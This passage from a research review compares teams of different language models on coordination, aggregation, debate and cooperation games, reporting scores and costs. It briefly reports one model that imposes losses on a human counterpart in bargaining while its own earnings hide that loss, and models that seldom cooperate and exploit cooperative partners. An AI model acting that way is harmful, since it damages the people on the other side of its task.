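Changing the prompt helped much more. When the researchers asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, a mixed set of models coordinated at least as well as people had in the original experiments. Two other prompts, about what stands out to people, had little effect. If a sentence can give different models a common reference point, buyers may easily lose any protection they get from sellers' different focal points.

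Conversation should also help, but it doesn't remove the problem. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave two models the same six-by-six maze but hid a different half of the squares from each. The models had to agree on every move, in whatever language they liked. Reaching the goal scores 1, and partial progress scores less.

Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, so miscommunication occurs even between identical models. Two copies of Grok-3, for example, failed because one gave the row first in its coordinates and the other gave the column first. Mixing lowered performance further for some pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. In contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 paired with either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1 scored higher than either model in the pair did with a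 copy of itself, though the differences were within the margin of error.

Performance also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. The opener tends to set the conventions, and o3 copied its partner's vaguer style when it went second. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the play of two weaker models. Pairs of copies had 40 percent lower odds of any disagreement than pairs of different models, but both disagreed about the same kinds of things. Much of the coordination loss in this task therefore seems to come from a poor start, which a designer can fix without making the team uniform.

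### Combining answers from different models

In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question without talking to each other, and an aggregator model writes the final answer from theirs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* that a team of open models scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni.

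*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison, between a mixed team and the same number of answers from one good model. With the same aggregator, six answers from the best of six models scored 65.7 percent, and one answer from each of the six scored 59.1 percent. On their own, the best model scored 53.1 percent and the six averaged 37.3 percent, so the mixed team started from much weaker answers.

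To hold ability constant, Li and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2-7B, which score within a quarter of a point of each other on MMLU, a broad academic exam. Combining three answers from each model scored 70.7 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for six answers from Llama and 69.0 percent for six from Qwen. The mixed team therefore scored about 0.6 points above the average of the two uniform teams, but below the all-Llama team. The average is a sensible baseline for a market, because buyers cannot choose which sellers they face. For a company that picks its own team, the best uniform team is the right baseline.

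The best case for mixing models comes from Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters vote on answers to seven tests of mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense. Four agents drawn from different models scored 67.3 percent, while 16 copies of one model scored 65.3 percent. When the agents also had different personas, two outscored the 16 copies.

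| Test | Mixed team | Best uniform team | Average uniform team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (Li and colleagues) | 59.1 | 65.7 | Not reported |
| MMLU, two equally able models (Li and colleagues) | 70.7 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| Three subjects mixed together (Li and colleagues) | 60.0 | 59.7 | Not reported |
| Seven tests, best score at any team size (Yang and colleagues) | 71.5 | Not reported | 65.5 |

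Yang and colleagues averaged the uniform teams' results across the three models, so their 6-point gain is an effect of mixing. It doesn't show that the mixed team would beat a uniform team of the best model. The two studies are compatible, since variety helps at a given level of ability, but a user who knows which model is best can often do better by using only that one.

The third row covers the case where nobody knows which model is best for a question. Li and colleagues mixed general-knowledge, coding and mathematics questions and used a specialist model for each subject. Two of their 13 mixed teams beat six answers from the best all-round model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Sending each question to the right specialist scored 62.7 percent, well above any mixed team. Having different models available therefore helps most when it is known which one to use for each question.

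Li and colleagues also estimated the effects of variety and ability separately, using about 70 teams per subject. An increase of one standard deviation in variety added 2.8 points in mathematics, 1.8 in general knowledge and 1.4 in coding. The same increase in average ability added 1.4 to 3.2 times as much.

Yang and colleagues recommend variety for problems that take several steps of reasoning. They are more cautious about tasks that rely on factual recall, and give Winogrande, a test of common sense, as an example. Their results don't fit that advice well, because different personas raised voting accuracy by 9 to 15 points on Winogrande but by at most 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

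### Debate between different models

In a debate, each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and may revise its own. A vote then decides the final answer. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) recommends using different models in debates, because those with different training may make up for each other's weaknesses.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 80 teams of three small open models on arithmetic, word problems, academic questions and common sense. Each team debated for three rounds. For comparison, the same three models gave nine independent answers and voted. Debate scored 88.4 percent and voting 89.4 percent, with nearly the same gap on a second set of problems. Both methods used the same mix of models, so the lower score comes from the debate rather than from mixing models.

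Once Ferreira and colleagues accounted for the members' ability, teams gained nothing from spanning more model families. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7 percent, three middling ones 87.0 percent and three weak ones 75.6 percent. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where most mixed debates scored between the worst and best uniform ones.

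Two of Ferreira and colleagues' results favor mixed teams. When most members started with the wrong answer, mixed teams corrected it 64 percent of the time and uniform teams 43 percent. Some weaker teams also beat their best member by a wide margin on academic and common-sense questions. The researchers picked 19 such cases because debate had gained at least 10 points, and in these cases voting gained 16.4 points. But the best member gave only one answer per question. Across all the models, taking nine answers from a single model rather than one answer added 7 to 8 points on these two tests, so the extra answers could explain almost half of the gain from voting.

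Repeated attempts explain many other reported benefits of teamwork. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times.

PACE also proves that when every agent has the same evidence, their messages add no information about the answer for an ideal reader of that evidence. Real models are not ideal readers, so a model from another family might still supply a fact or method that its partner never learned. Discussion should help more when agents hold different evidence, provided they use it well. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test of such a task with one open model, the debating agents did worse than random guessing among four options.

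A strong member is wasted if the others outvote it or talk it into a compromise. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell 6 to 41 percent short of their expert's performance even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. Members tended to average their views, especially in larger teams. Averaging also made it harder for a malicious member to mislead the team, so giving the expert full control would weaken that protection.

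Giving the weaker model a subordinate job avoids much of the loss. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested a lead model that plans the work and delegates parts of it. An 8-billion-parameter lead scored 23.0 percent with 1.7-billion-parameter helpers and 23.6 percent with 32-billion-parameter helpers. Training may also help. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a team of two different base models gained 5 points from debating after both had been trained to debate.

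### When one member bears the loss

Teammates who share one score cannot profit at each other's expense, but agents working for different owners can, even when cooperation would be best for everyone. *Stag hunt* games model this situation. In the version used in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), two players who both hunt a stag get 4 points each, and two who both hunt hares get 2 each. If only one hunts the stag, it gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3.

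Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the partner will also hunt it at least two times in three. Suppose one model always hunts stags and another always hunts hares. Two stag hunters average 4 points per player and two hare hunters average 2, so the mean for uniform pairs is 3. The mixed pair averages 1.5, which makes the mixing effect −1.5. Only the cooperative model loses from mixing, getting 0 points instead of 4, while the other gets 3 instead of 2.

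In some settings, models seem to differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) had models play a cooperation game with their neighbors in a network. In mixed networks, Mistral cooperated 94 to 100 percent of the time and Phi3 only 28 to 37 percent. In networks made up of a single model, Mistral always cooperated and Phi3 again cooperated much less. Both models seem to have behaved similarly regardless of their neighbors, which leaves Mistral open to exploitation.

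Such habits can be hard to see in a uniform group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that copies of a model that responds to the stakes may play exactly like copies of one that follows a fixed rule. The study therefore also mixes two models in groups of six, with one model filling from one to five of the places.

Model family does not reliably predict these habits. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found marked differences between families, but also between variants of closely related models. In *CoopEval* (2026), every modern model failed to cooperate in basic social dilemmas, so there was no cooperation for mixing to disrupt. Rules added to support cooperation worked in mixed populations, but some worked far better than others.

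Aharon and colleagues measured how a loss is split between two players, which few studies have done. In their bargaining game, the players separately decide who should get each of several disks, and both are penalized for every disagreement. They matched GPT-oss models with choices that people had made in an earlier experiment. The person's side earned an average of 32.0 with the 120-billion-parameter model but only 18.8 with the 20-billion-parameter one. Both models earned about 28.5, so the smaller model's owner would not have noticed the other side's loss from the model's own earnings.

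### The expense of running and testing mixed teams

Debate is expensive because each member rereads what the others wrote. According to PACE, if K agents debate for T rounds and reread the full transcript each time, they use as many tokens (the units of text that vendors charge for) as

KT + K²T(T − 1)r / 2

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. For three agents, three rounds and r = 0.8, that is about 31 answers. Ferreira and colleagues measured the same ratio in debates between copies of one model, which used 3.4 times as many tokens as nine separate answers and took 1.6 times as long. A uniform team pays this too, so a company can avoid most of it by having different models vote instead of debate.

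More varied teams require more testing. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 agents, each taking up to nine hours of computing, to check one method in one game. For language models, the main problem is the number of possible teams. Davidson and colleagues tested all 32 of their models with copies of themselves but only selected mixed pairs. Because it matters who speaks first, 32 models form 992 mixed pairs. Testing them all at the study's minimum of 50 conversations per pair would take 49,600 conversations, compared with 3,200 for the uniform pairs. Adding one more model would create 64 more mixed pairs.
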